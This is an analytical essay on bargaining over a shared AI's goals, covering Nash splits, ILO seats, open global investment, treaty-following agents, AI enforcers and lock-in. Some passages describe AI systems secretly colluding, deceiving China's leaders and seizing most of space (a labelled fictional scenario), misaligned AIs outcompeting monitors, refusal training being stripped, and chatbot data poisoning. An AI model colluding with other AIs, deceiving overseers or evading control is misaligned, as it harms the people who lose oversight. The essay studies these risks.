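Suppose companies A and B and a body representing the public consider building a shared AI worth 100. Without a deal, A would get 50 from an AI of its own, B would get 30 and the public nothing. The deal creates an extra 20, which the Nash solution splits equally because it maximises the product of the parties' gains. A ends up with about 56.7, B with 36.7 and the public with 6.7.

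Now suppose A splits into two companies, each worth 25 on its own, and both demand a seat in the negotiations. The four bargainers divide the extra 20 equally, so each gains 5. A's side gets 60, B gets 35 and the public gets 5. The AI is no better, and A's side would do no better without a deal than before. It gets 3.3 more than it did before the split only because two companies can now refuse to sign instead of one.

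The economist John Harsanyi noticed the same effect in the opposite direction, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox. If A and B merge, they could get 80 without a deal, and they split the extra 20 equally with the public. Together they get 90, compared with 93.3 as separate companies. The merger leaves them worse off, even though people usually form alliances to gain strength, because they now have one claim on the gains instead of two.

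Chae and Heidhues extend the Nash solution to coalitions by treating each one as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can be profitable in other settings. The result also depends on the bargaining procedure. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, members of a coalition keep the same chance to make proposals as everyone else, and in the paper's example the disadvantage of forming a coalition disappears.

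Splitting an AI company may leave each half worth much less than half of the whole, because the halves would have to duplicate staff and could no longer pool their computing power. In this example, A gains only if its halves would together get more than about 43.3 without a deal. A weighted Nash solution can also remove the incentive to split. If each half counts as half a bargainer, A's side gets 56.7 again. But someone then has to rule that the halves are really one party, and the halves will probably dispute that.

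Changing who sits at the table can alter the result in other ways:

| Situation | A's side | B | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the public each have one seat | 56.7 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| A splits in two | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| A and B leave the public out | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The public has ten seats | 51.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| The government bars A from building its own AI | 23.3 | 53.3 | 23.3 |

The public gains the most from extra seats because it starts with nothing. Ten consumer groups, unions and city governments, each able to block the deal, would together get two and a half times as much as one body representing everyone. Companies would have good reason to insist on a single representative for the public.

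A government can change the result far more than any of these manoeuvres can. If it bans A from building an AI alone, A's disagreement point falls from 50 to 0 and its share falls by more than half. The public's share more than triples, so a government that really did represent the public would be tempted to issue the ban just before the talks. B would gain as much as the public, so it might lobby for the ban.

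States have also tried to multiply their seats. In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for a seat in the United Nations General Assembly for each of its sixteen republics, arguing partly that Britain could count on the votes of its dominions. At Yalta the following February, Stalin settled for two extra seats, for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which gave the Soviet Union control of three of the original 51 votes. The extra votes helped it much less than splitting helps A, because the Assembly decides by majority and no member can block a decision alone. Extra seats are most valuable where every party has a veto, as in the Nash solution.

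### Votes for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the best-known case of non-state groups voting alongside governments. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can oppose the government of the same country. Adopting a labour convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments hold half the votes and can't adopt a convention by themselves, but governments and workers together can adopt one even if every employer delegate votes against it.

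Intelsat also let telecommunications bodies sign its investment agreement, but each represented the state that had designated it, whereas the ILO's employers and workers are supposed to represent themselves.

Because the ILO fixes the number of seats for each group, splitting brings no extra votes. A country whose union movement breaks into five federations still sends one workers' delegate, and the federations compete for that seat. One such dispute led to the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1921 the Dutch government chose a workers' delegate in agreement with three union federations, which together had more members than the country's largest federation. The largest federation complained, and in 1922 the court sided with the government.

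A harder dispute followed when the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954. Employers from market economies objected that managers of Soviet state factories were really government officials, and that seating them as employers would give the Soviet government an extra vote. Negotiators over a shared AI would face the same problem with any developer that has close ties to a government. They would also have to decide who represents users, who have no equivalent of a trade union.

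The ILO is a weaker precedent for carrying out the delegates' decisions. Its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and those countries then pass laws that employers have to follow. The objective of a shared AI takes effect when a developer trains a model to pursue it. A developer that lost the vote on the objective would still run the training, and could do it badly or slowly. Making the developer comply would again require a state with authority over it.

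### Open global investment

The ILO's method requires someone to choose the groups. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, people and governments would become parties by buying shares in one or more companies developing AGI under government regulation. The companies would sell shares worldwide, including to citizens and governments of rival countries.

In Bostrom's example of a single American company, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might reserve shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and some of the thousand-vote shares for founders. No country could own more than some high limit, such as 20%. The US government might help the company by restricting its competitors' access to chips and by waiving antitrust law so that the company could buy those competitors.

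Bostrom thinks the model could work because it relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution designed for AGI. The model would also give rich and influential people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company. A rival power could invest in the leading project and share its profits instead of racing against it. Companies and investors already have something close to this arrangement, so governments would not need to negotiate a treaty first.

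One objection is that wealthier people would have more votes. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, and compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. An AGI project owned by the US government would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

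That comparison is fair for profits but not for control. Anthropic's sale of shares brought it closer to Bostrom's model by letting the public invest, but gave buyers little say. A foreign wealth fund with 20% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would cast about 10% of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it even if every other shareholder agreed with it. Investors who wanted to influence Claude's goals would have a better chance as large customers. Bostrom's model also leaves the AI's objective to the company. Shareholders elect directors and governments set rules, but investors don't bargain over how much each investor's wishes count.

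The bigger worry is expropriation. A host government has reason to welcome foreign investors while the company needs money, but less reason to honour their shares once the AI is very valuable. This is a commitment problem like those Fearon describes. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they may make huge profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses. Investors who foresee expropriation will pay less for their shares, and a rival government will keep its own project going. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their projects anyway, and hopes mainly to make those projects smaller or less urgent.

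Bostrom suggests several protections. Governments could promise not to nationalise the company, preferably in a treaty. The company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise. It could also fit data centres in the host country with remote switches. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

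These measures would help, but a promise offers little protection if breaking it brings a large enough gain. Smaller countries could threaten to hurt the host by seizing data centres abroad, a threat companies can't make. The switches would be less useful against a host that had already copied the AI onto other machines. All three measures also depend on other governments to protect the shareholders, so a model designed around private ownership still relies on bargains between states.

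### If governments take over the companies' role

The companies and the government may not remain separate parties for long. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It addresses the objection that companies, not the government, are building the technology. The government can buy the capabilities it wants, and has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million. It may also become more closely involved in the companies' work.

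Even if it does neither, its rivals may assume otherwise. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. A government that thinks this way will hold the US government responsible for whatever goals an American company gives its AI. Patell and Guest's list of measures includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set AI models' behaviour.

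If governments did absorb the companies' role, the interstate model would fit better, because there would be fewer parties and each would have a threat of its own. So far, though, the companies have kept some independence. Chesterman describes a public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose chief executive did not want Claude used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The government could pressure the company in many ways, but it did not write the company's policies. During such a dispute, neither the government nor the company could make a reliable promise to a third party about Claude's goals without the other's consent.

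Reis argues that AI researchers and engineers can also influence world politics, because they are in short supply and can leave. In 2018 Google's staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis admits that such resistance seems to have weakened since. But carrying out an agreement on a shared AI's goals would still require researchers and engineers to build the AI, and they could refuse to work for a company or a government.

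### What a contract can promise

Companies have a major advantage over states because courts can make them keep their word. If company A breaks a contract with company B, B can sue, and the court can take A's money. Companies from different countries can go to arbitration instead, and courts in most countries will enforce the result. Forethought notes that private parties can in principle avoid the enforcement problem that great powers face.

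Courts can also limit threat advantage by releasing someone from a contract signed under duress, though only in fairly extreme cases. A could still hold out for a larger share because it would do well alone, but it could not lawfully get one by threatening to sabotage B's computers.

Contracts become less useful when the benefits lie far in the future. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Forethought concludes that courts today would not recognise many deals about the new wealth that advanced AI might create. The parties could instead each deposit existing money with a third party, and whoever breaks the deal would forfeit their deposit. But this won't deter a party that deposits 5 and can later gain 50 by breaking its promise.

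Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American and European law is meant to prevent competitors like A and B from agreeing to stop competing, make one product and divide the proceeds. Some joint ventures are legal, and the companies could argue that building one AI together is safer than racing to build two. But courts won't enforce an unlawful agreement, and regulators can punish companies for signing one. This is why Bostrom's single-company version includes an antitrust waiver from the government. A and B would need a similar waiver, and the government could ask for a say in the AI's goals in return.

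Individuals would also need protection from their own bargains. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Forethought recounts that most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. If every adult received an equal weight in a shared AI's objective and could sell it, the weights would be even harder to value than the vouchers were, and might not stay equal for long.

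Most democracies deal with this problem by banning the sale of votes, although American voters can in effect swap theirs. The same rule would suit personal weights, at least until people understood what their weights were worth. Forethought also considers capping the share of future resources that anyone could commit early, for example at 10%, which would limit the damage from a bad decision.

### Choosing the parties before the shares

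When states negotiate, they usually know who the parties are and can start by negotiating shares. Companies and individuals would first have to settle the list of parties, because anyone who can add or remove a party can change the shares without conceding anything. The existing parties can't be trusted to draw up the list by themselves. In the example, A and B each gain 3.3 by leaving the public out.

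The ILO's approach is the most useful precedent. The parties could agree on the groups and each group's votes, then let the members of each group compete for its seats. The rules would have to cover what happens when a developer splits, buys a competitor or comes under government control, any of which could happen within a few years. They would also need a way for new developers to join, or the membership list would soon be out of date.

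Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in legal scholar Matthijs Maas's long book on global AI governance, and objects that the word hides important differences between states, international institutions and companies. Governments seem best placed to specify who "we" includes, since they can compel companies to attend and already claim to speak for the public. But they would have to include more than the countries that usually take part. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

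## When the AI itself enforces the agreement

States that have agreed on a shared AI's goals still need a reason to keep the agreement, because no court can compel them to, as one could compel companies. Most treaties last because the parties expect to deal with each other again and would lose more by cheating than they would gain. A sufficiently capable AI might replace that mechanism by enforcing the agreement itself.

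### Why states keep their promises

Economists study such promises with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states each choose to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only one round, a state scores higher by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

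Now suppose they play indefinitely, and each keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. The outcome depends on the discount factor, which is how much a state values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. With a factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating brings 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. With a factor of 0.3, keeping the agreement is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The totals are equal at 0.5, so the agreement is self-enforcing if both states have a discount factor of at least 0.5.

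This assumes that each state notices cheating after one round. If detection takes two rounds, the cheating state gets the payoff of 5 twice, and the discount factor must be at least 0.71. Good monitoring can therefore make up for some impatience.

Patience cannot sustain an agreement if one act of cheating leaves the other side permanently unable to retaliate, because the cheater then gets 5 in every round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. If cheating has only a one-in-four chance of disabling the other side for good, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. If the chance is one in two, no amount of patience is enough.

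Forethought suggests that two great powers could share the gains from AI by growing in step and retaliating against small violations, but only if no single violation could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was based on similar reasoning. It limited defences against nuclear missiles so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of AI agreement by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement based only on verification may look less stable by this measure, because a party can defect suddenly.

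### Why a longer future can delay a deal

States also have to choose a deal before they can enforce it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models the two problems together. In the model, two states prefer different deals, and both go without one until one of them gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal. A longer future makes either deal easier to enforce, but it also makes each state's preferred deal worth more to it, so both have more reason to hold out.

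Suppose a state could hold out for 60% of a yearly prize of 1 instead of accepting 50%. The extra 0.1 a year is worth 1 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and 10 at 0.99. If the state gets nothing while it waits, it still gains by holding out as long as the other side gives in within about 1.7 years at 0.9, or about 18 years at 0.99.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the version of the model with the longest delays, the states then agree within a year about 63% of the time. If leaders discounted the future by 1% a year, the chance of agreeing within a year would be below 10% by the same formula.

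Fearon expects costly standoffs only in some cases, because real negotiators can usually offer compromises. In models that allow this, fully informed parties settle at once, while parties with private information may settle quickly or wait a long time. The historical studies Fearon reviews suggest that governments get stuck over terms at least as often as over fear of cheating. But governments that think a deal would be unenforceable rarely negotiate seriously, so studies of actual negotiations probably understate how often that fear prevents agreement.

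An AI that enforced an agreement forever would take both of Fearon's effects to the extreme. Cheating would never benefit a party, but any share a party conceded would be lost permanently. The parties would therefore move their whole conflict into the first negotiation.

A perfect enforcer would also make more lopsided deals possible. Suppose two states divide a joint payoff of 6 unequally, and both have a discount factor of 0.6. A deal that gives one state less than 2.6 a round won't last, because that state would do better to cheat. A perfect enforcer could hold the state to any deal that gives it more than 1, its payoff when both cheat. The weaker state would then lose the protection it gets from being able to break a bad deal.

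The parties might still agree quickly. In Fearon's model, states hold out for less time when going without a deal hurts them more, and a race to build rival superintelligences could hurt them badly. But they would then be making permanent decisions in a hurry.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The least drastic design relies on each state's own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states build agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

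They argue that ordinary AI agents could weaken treaties. A government that wants to break a treaty currently needs people to do it, and some of them may refuse, tell the press or worry about being prosecuted. An agent that does what its government wants provides none of these checks. It might even break a treaty without orders to help its government, and other countries would struggle to tell whether the government had ordered it.

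A treaty-following agent would reason through several steps before acting:

1. It looks for anything in its instructions or its plan that the treaty might forbid.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what the provision could mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach, and refuses if that chance is higher than the treaty allows.

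Suppose a treaty between A and B forbids interfering with the other side's power grid, and a ministry in A asks its agent to map the weak points in B's grid. The agent has to decide whether mapping counts as interfering. By default, it would apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in context and considering the treaty's purpose. But government lawyers often choose the most favourable interpretation they can defend, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that never did the same. A's agents might allow the mapping while B's would call it a breach. If A and B shared one AI, they would get a single interpretation but have no second one to compare it with.

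No treaty can cover every case. But agents can search very long documents, so negotiators could cover many more situations than usual and state the treaty's purpose clearly to guide agents in the remaining cases. Longer treaties and a clear purpose might not help when many agents divide up a task, because each could conclude that its own part was legal even if the whole operation breached the treaty.

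Someone could also tamper with what the agents read. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreting a treaty includes considering how the parties have applied it since signing, and much of the evidence of this is online. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time. Agents could be safer if they relied only on authenticated records, but a government could still switch to agents that ignored the treaty.

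*Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on legal issues and refuse an illegal action. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties may not need the AI to reason like a human lawyer, and could instead test agents on difficult cases until both sides accepted the answers. In 2025, AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition for students received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. Models have improved considerably since then, so legal skill is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

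For a shared AI, treaty-following would work best for the list of forbidden actions. It would do less to settle how much weight each principal's goals get, because a list of what to refuse doesn't specify how to divide a budget between two principals.

### AI that binds its own builder

In a more demanding design, each side builds an AI that enforces the agreement against that side itself. A's system might, for example, shut down A's own data centres if A exceeded an agreed limit on computing power.

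Patell and Guest explain why a state might need to go this far to reassure its rivals. A state that plans to dominate the others has at least as much reason to look peaceful as a peaceful state does, because it has more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready. It will therefore accept the burden of any reassuring gesture, as long as that burden doesn't depend on what it does later. A penalty for breaking the agreement would change its incentives only if it exceeded the gain, which could be enormous. Even a sincere government may change its mind once it has overwhelming power, or lose office to a government with other plans.

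Patell and Guest therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make some actions extremely difficult or impossible. A state's AI might lack the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or always refuse to use them.

The obvious party to capture such a system is its builder. Anyone who has a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily undo the usual training that makes it refuse requests. A government could also use an AI that is bound by the agreement to develop one that isn't. To prevent this, each AI would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely hard, and warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen principles.

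The other side also has to trust how the system interprets the agreement. This would be easier with a very simple device. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions, for example, Soviet nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. Anyone who knows what triggers such a device can predict what it will do, but it will handle unforeseen events badly. A system with better judgement would cope with more situations but be harder for outsiders to predict.

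In theory, two AIs could solve this problem by reading each other's code. Each side would hand its decision to a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical. Both programs would cooperate even in a single round, because a side that rewrote its program to cheat would immediately lose the other's cooperation. This would work even if one act of cheating could be decisive, since it doesn't rely on later punishment. But current AI systems are far too opaque for anyone to check them this way.

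Self-binding can also make threats more effective. In the earlier territorial dispute, war was worth 0.5 of the prize to A and 0.3 to B. If A builds an AI that will start a war unless A gets at least 0.69, B does best to accept 0.31. B could gain a similar advantage by committing first to accept nothing below 0.49. If both commit at once, their demands add up to 1.18 and they go to war, even though both would have preferred any split in the bargaining range. States would therefore be wise to agree on which commitments are acceptable before either can build such a system.

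### An enforcer that both sides build

The parties could avoid relying on each other's systems by building one enforcer together. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an arbitrator that is much more capable than the AIs it judges and probably has no goals besides arbitrating. If several parties of similar ability build the arbitrator, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. The arbitrator might only check whether the parties intend to keep their promises, or it might also punish them for breaking them.

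Such a system could be expensive, because it would need much more computing power than any of the AIs it judged and would have to keep growing as they did. The parties would pay for it only while the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost. They might need it only temporarily if they made their most important agreements early and those agreements proved stable.

The AI would interpret the agreement it enforces, including in cases nobody had foreseen, so the parties would depend heavily on its design. The protection against secret bias also assumes that the parties can understand what they are building about equally well.

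AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three superhuman AIs are close to war. Elara-3 serves the United States, while Agent-4 and China's Deep-2 pursue their own goals. The three agree to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

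The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the split. Publicly, its job is to enforce an arms-control treaty between governments. The White House knows about the secret deal, but China's leaders do not. For several months, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, while factories begin making chips that can run only Consensus-1. Consensus-1 then works as its designers intended. The Chinese government is overthrown, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space.

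Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, but they get most of the prize because Elara-3 is more worried about the destruction it would cause. As in Kıbrıs's tariff example, the more cautious side gets a worse deal, but here Consensus-1 makes the result permanent.

The scenario's author says the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, while many world leaders trust it by mistake. They think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and they are too easily outwitted to find out. Building an enforcer jointly protects only those who can take a real part in designing it. Consensus-1 also differs from the "consensus" superintelligence OscarD suggested, because it carries out a contract and has no broader idea of the good that might lead it to help people the contract left out.

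A story is weak evidence about what would happen. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author isn't sure whether those problems reflect something real or a lack of imagination.

### When the enforcer has goals of its own

Consensus-1 never tries to get anything for itself. A real enforcer might, in which case it would become another party to the bargain.

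Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties dividing a fixed amount of resources. Mohseni assumes only that the AI acts as if it has goals, which may differ from what its developers intended, and makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

Suppose humans need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them no larger a share than the fraction of its output it would lose without their help. If it would lose 30%, a deal can leave both sides better off. If it would lose only 10%, it has no reason to give humans 20%, unless they can also threaten to destroy more than another 10% of its output. Mohseni assumes that humans will have less leverage from both their help and their threats as AI becomes more capable.

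Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. That could be worse than life before AI if the AI would then outbid them for land and energy.

Humans who expect worse terms later might stop the development of more powerful AI, even if both they and the AI could gain from continuing. The AI could prevent this by making a binding promise about future terms. But the enforcement mechanism would have to bind an AI that might later outwit it, and the terms would reflect each side's bargaining power at the time of the deal. Mohseni concludes that humans should build ways to enforce such promises while they can still stop the transition to more powerful AI.

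Relying on the law instead doesn't remove the difficulty, because binding institutions, in Mohseni's words, "move the alignment question to the enforcer." Once humans have lost their leverage, either another AI would have to enforce the law or the shared AI would need some internal constraint that made it comply.

The paper also gives a reason not to build the enforcer from the same family of models as the agents it monitors. Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and would therefore spread faster. Monitors can stop this by taking enough from the misaligned AIs, say half their resources on average. But if the monitors come from the same population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above 60%.

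Mohseni's conclusions depend on the unproven assumption that AI will become less dependent on people. An AI whose goals were easy to satisfy would also need much less concern for humans in order to treat them well. And if an AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, the bargain would be with whoever controlled it. But governments that give an AI the power to punish them should at least consider how they would negotiate with the AI itself, which they have never had to do with a treaty.

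### An interpreter the parties accept

Supporters of a joint enforcer can reply that it might still be easier to trust than any army. An army takes orders from one government, and rival governments cannot test what that army will do in ten years. The parties could watch each other throughout a joint AI's training and test it on thousands of imaginary disputes before giving it any power. Forethought makes a similar case for AI arbiters in private deals. These arbiters would have no personal relationship with the parties, their biases might be easier to audit, and they could earn a reputation by answering many similar questions fairly.

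This is a good argument for using an AI as a judge, but a weaker one for letting it enforce its own rulings. An AI that passed every test might behave differently once nobody could overrule it. The parties can correct or replace a biased judge much more easily if they still control the means of enforcement.

States have long separated judging disputes from enforcing the rulings. In 1872, five arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in Britain. Each country had chosen one arbitrator, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil had chosen the other three. Britain paid, although its own arbitrator had dissented and no higher authority could have forced it to.

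An interpreter can lose the support of the parties to an agreement. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Its rulings mattered only as long as the parties accepted its authority, and the same is true when an AI interprets the agreement. A shared AI's objective will contain words that its principals understand differently, and stricter enforcement will not settle whose understanding is correct.

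Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could set up a tribunal to guide treaty-following agents. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, and the agents could apply its reasoning to new ones. The agents would have to do this constantly, because a single agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year and human judges could review only a few. The principals of a shared AI would also have to decide what it does while it waits for a ruling. Even pausing would favour whichever principal benefited from delay.

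The parties would have to negotiate the choice of interpreter, as Forethought acknowledges when it discusses which AI model to use as an arbiter and how to word the question. If the parties continued to enforce the agreement themselves, they would also be back in the repeated game, which works only while no single act of cheating can be decisive.

A tribunal may also drift from what the states originally wanted. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the states might then withdraw and negotiate another treaty. But they might be unable to leave if they had given a permanent AI enforcer power over all of them.

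## When the agreement cannot be revised

States seldom follow an agreement for decades exactly as signed. When the terms no longer match the parties' power or wishes, they amend the text, reinterpret it, tolerate breaches, withdraw or, at worst, go to war. An AI that permanently enforced the original terms would prevent all of these responses, including the ones that no treaty mentions.

### How agreements between states bend

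Amendment is the official route, and it can be very slow. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved reforms that would double members' quotas to about $659 billion and shift more than 6% of quota shares, mainly towards emerging economies, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). Three fifths of the members, with the usual 85% of the votes, had to accept the central amendment, so it had to wait for the US Congress. Congress approved it on 18 December 2015, and it came into force on 26 January 2016. The People's Bank of China, in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*, noted the "protracted delay" and promised to keep working for further reform.

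According to the Observer Research Foundation, emerging economies had waited five years for an extra 2.6% of the voting rights. Manulak (2022), in *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, points to two general obstacles to changing international institutions. The reasons for change build up gradually, and many governments have to act together.

Lebanon's political system had no working procedure for changing each group's share of parliamentary seats. The groups were religious communities rather than states, but their bargain resembled an agreement on weights. In 1943 Christian and Muslim leaders settled on six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones. They based the ratio on a 1932 census that had found a small Christian majority. The Muslim population then grew faster, and no government has held another census, partly because the result would reopen the bargain.

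Civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975 and killed perhaps 150,000 people. The ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament was only one of several causes, which also included fighting over armed Palestinian groups and intervention by neighbouring countries. In 1989 the surviving members of the last parliament, elected in 1972, met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed to replace the old division of 54 Christian and 45 Muslim seats with 54 of each. The accord also promised to abolish religious quotas eventually but set no deadline, and the equal split remains.

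The Antarctic Treaty has aged better. The twelve states that signed it in 1959 set aside their disputes over territory and banned military activity on the continent. They did not know how valuable its resources would be, so they included an opportunity for review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. The treaty did not expire in 1991, but from then on any full member could demand a review conference, and a state could give notice to leave if changes approved there failed to take effect within two years. No member has demanded a conference. In 1991 the members signed a separate protocol that banned mining.

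States also adapt agreements without changing their text. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour, but members have long treated an abstention as sufficient. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that negotiators choose vague language deliberately. Governments can also overlook a breach. When France and Germany exceeded the euro area's limit on budget deficits in 2003, finance ministers suspended the procedure that might have led to fines. They loosened the rules two years later.

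A state can often leave a treaty that no longer suits it at all. After giving six months' notice, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Any of these escape routes can help a powerful state avoid its obligations, but they also allow agreements to last despite mistakes in their terms.

### A goal that lasts for millions of years

In all these cases, people who disliked the old terms eventually gained enough influence to change them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could end this pattern. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed goal, and an institution that competently pursues it, for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to do this.

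Written rules preserve a goal poorly because they do not cover new situations. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the goal in a mind instead, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Whenever an unclear case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling.

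Copying also protects the stored goal from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption each year, independently of the others, and the institution trusts the majority. With three copies, the majority fails about once in 3,400 years. With five, the majority fails about once in 100,000 years, and the institution can replace damaged copies long before then. If the institution spreads the copies around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

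States have collapsed in the past for reasons that might no longer apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also cause change just by being there. Japan's government had almost suppressed guns, but began to buy them again when American warships arrived in 1853. A world government, or something nearly as broad, would face no outsiders.

Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, and the institution could restore one from a copy after an accident or an assassination.

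New technology can favour new values. Printing helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. But a new technology changes who rules only if the rivals are already fairly evenly matched. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that any invention could help a powerless group overtake an institution that already dominated the economy and could make as many loyal AIs as it needed.

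Coups usually succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside. AIs that shared the institution's goal would do neither. They could also prevent a popular uprising by watching the population. In a world with far more AIs than people, even assigning one human-level AI to watch each person would take up only a small part of the economy.

### Where the argument is weakest

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that information can be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that its AIs would keep their goals, and admit that their arguments do not rule out every source of drift. An AI has to keep learning to act competently, and learning may change the concepts that define its goal.

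Suppose a shared AI must protect "the citizens of A and B", and engineers later learn to make digital copies of people. A fresh copy of the original judge would have to learn about them before it could rule on whether they count. Its ruling might depend on who explained the subject and the order in which they presented it. The proposed remedy is to give many copies of the judge different explanations and compare their rulings. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could pick a tolerable answer and avoid the subject from then on. In the extreme case, it would halt philosophy and technology. Stagnation is also why the three researchers are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth.

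If the judge's opinion changed after it learned something, two principals might also disagree about whether the change was progress or drift. Comparing copies would show that the opinion had changed, but not which principal was right.

Majority voting also works only when errors are independent. If every copy came from the same flawed training run, they would all make the same mistake and voting would not correct it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this limit, and their main worry about the institution's defences is a cyberattack that works everywhere at once.

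The argument also depends on developers being able to give an AI the intended goal. The three expect this to be easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could spend years on testing without falling behind less careful rivals. But the institution has that time only once it is dominant, so two governments racing each other would have to solve the harder version of the problem first. If the governments failed, the three would expect misaligned AIs to take over, which would be another kind of lock-in.

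Some of the historical causes of change may matter less than they appear to. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Removing one cause of change would therefore achieve little if the others remained. The case for lock-in depends mostly on removing rivals and disloyal supporters, which would require a degree of dominance that no state has ever had.

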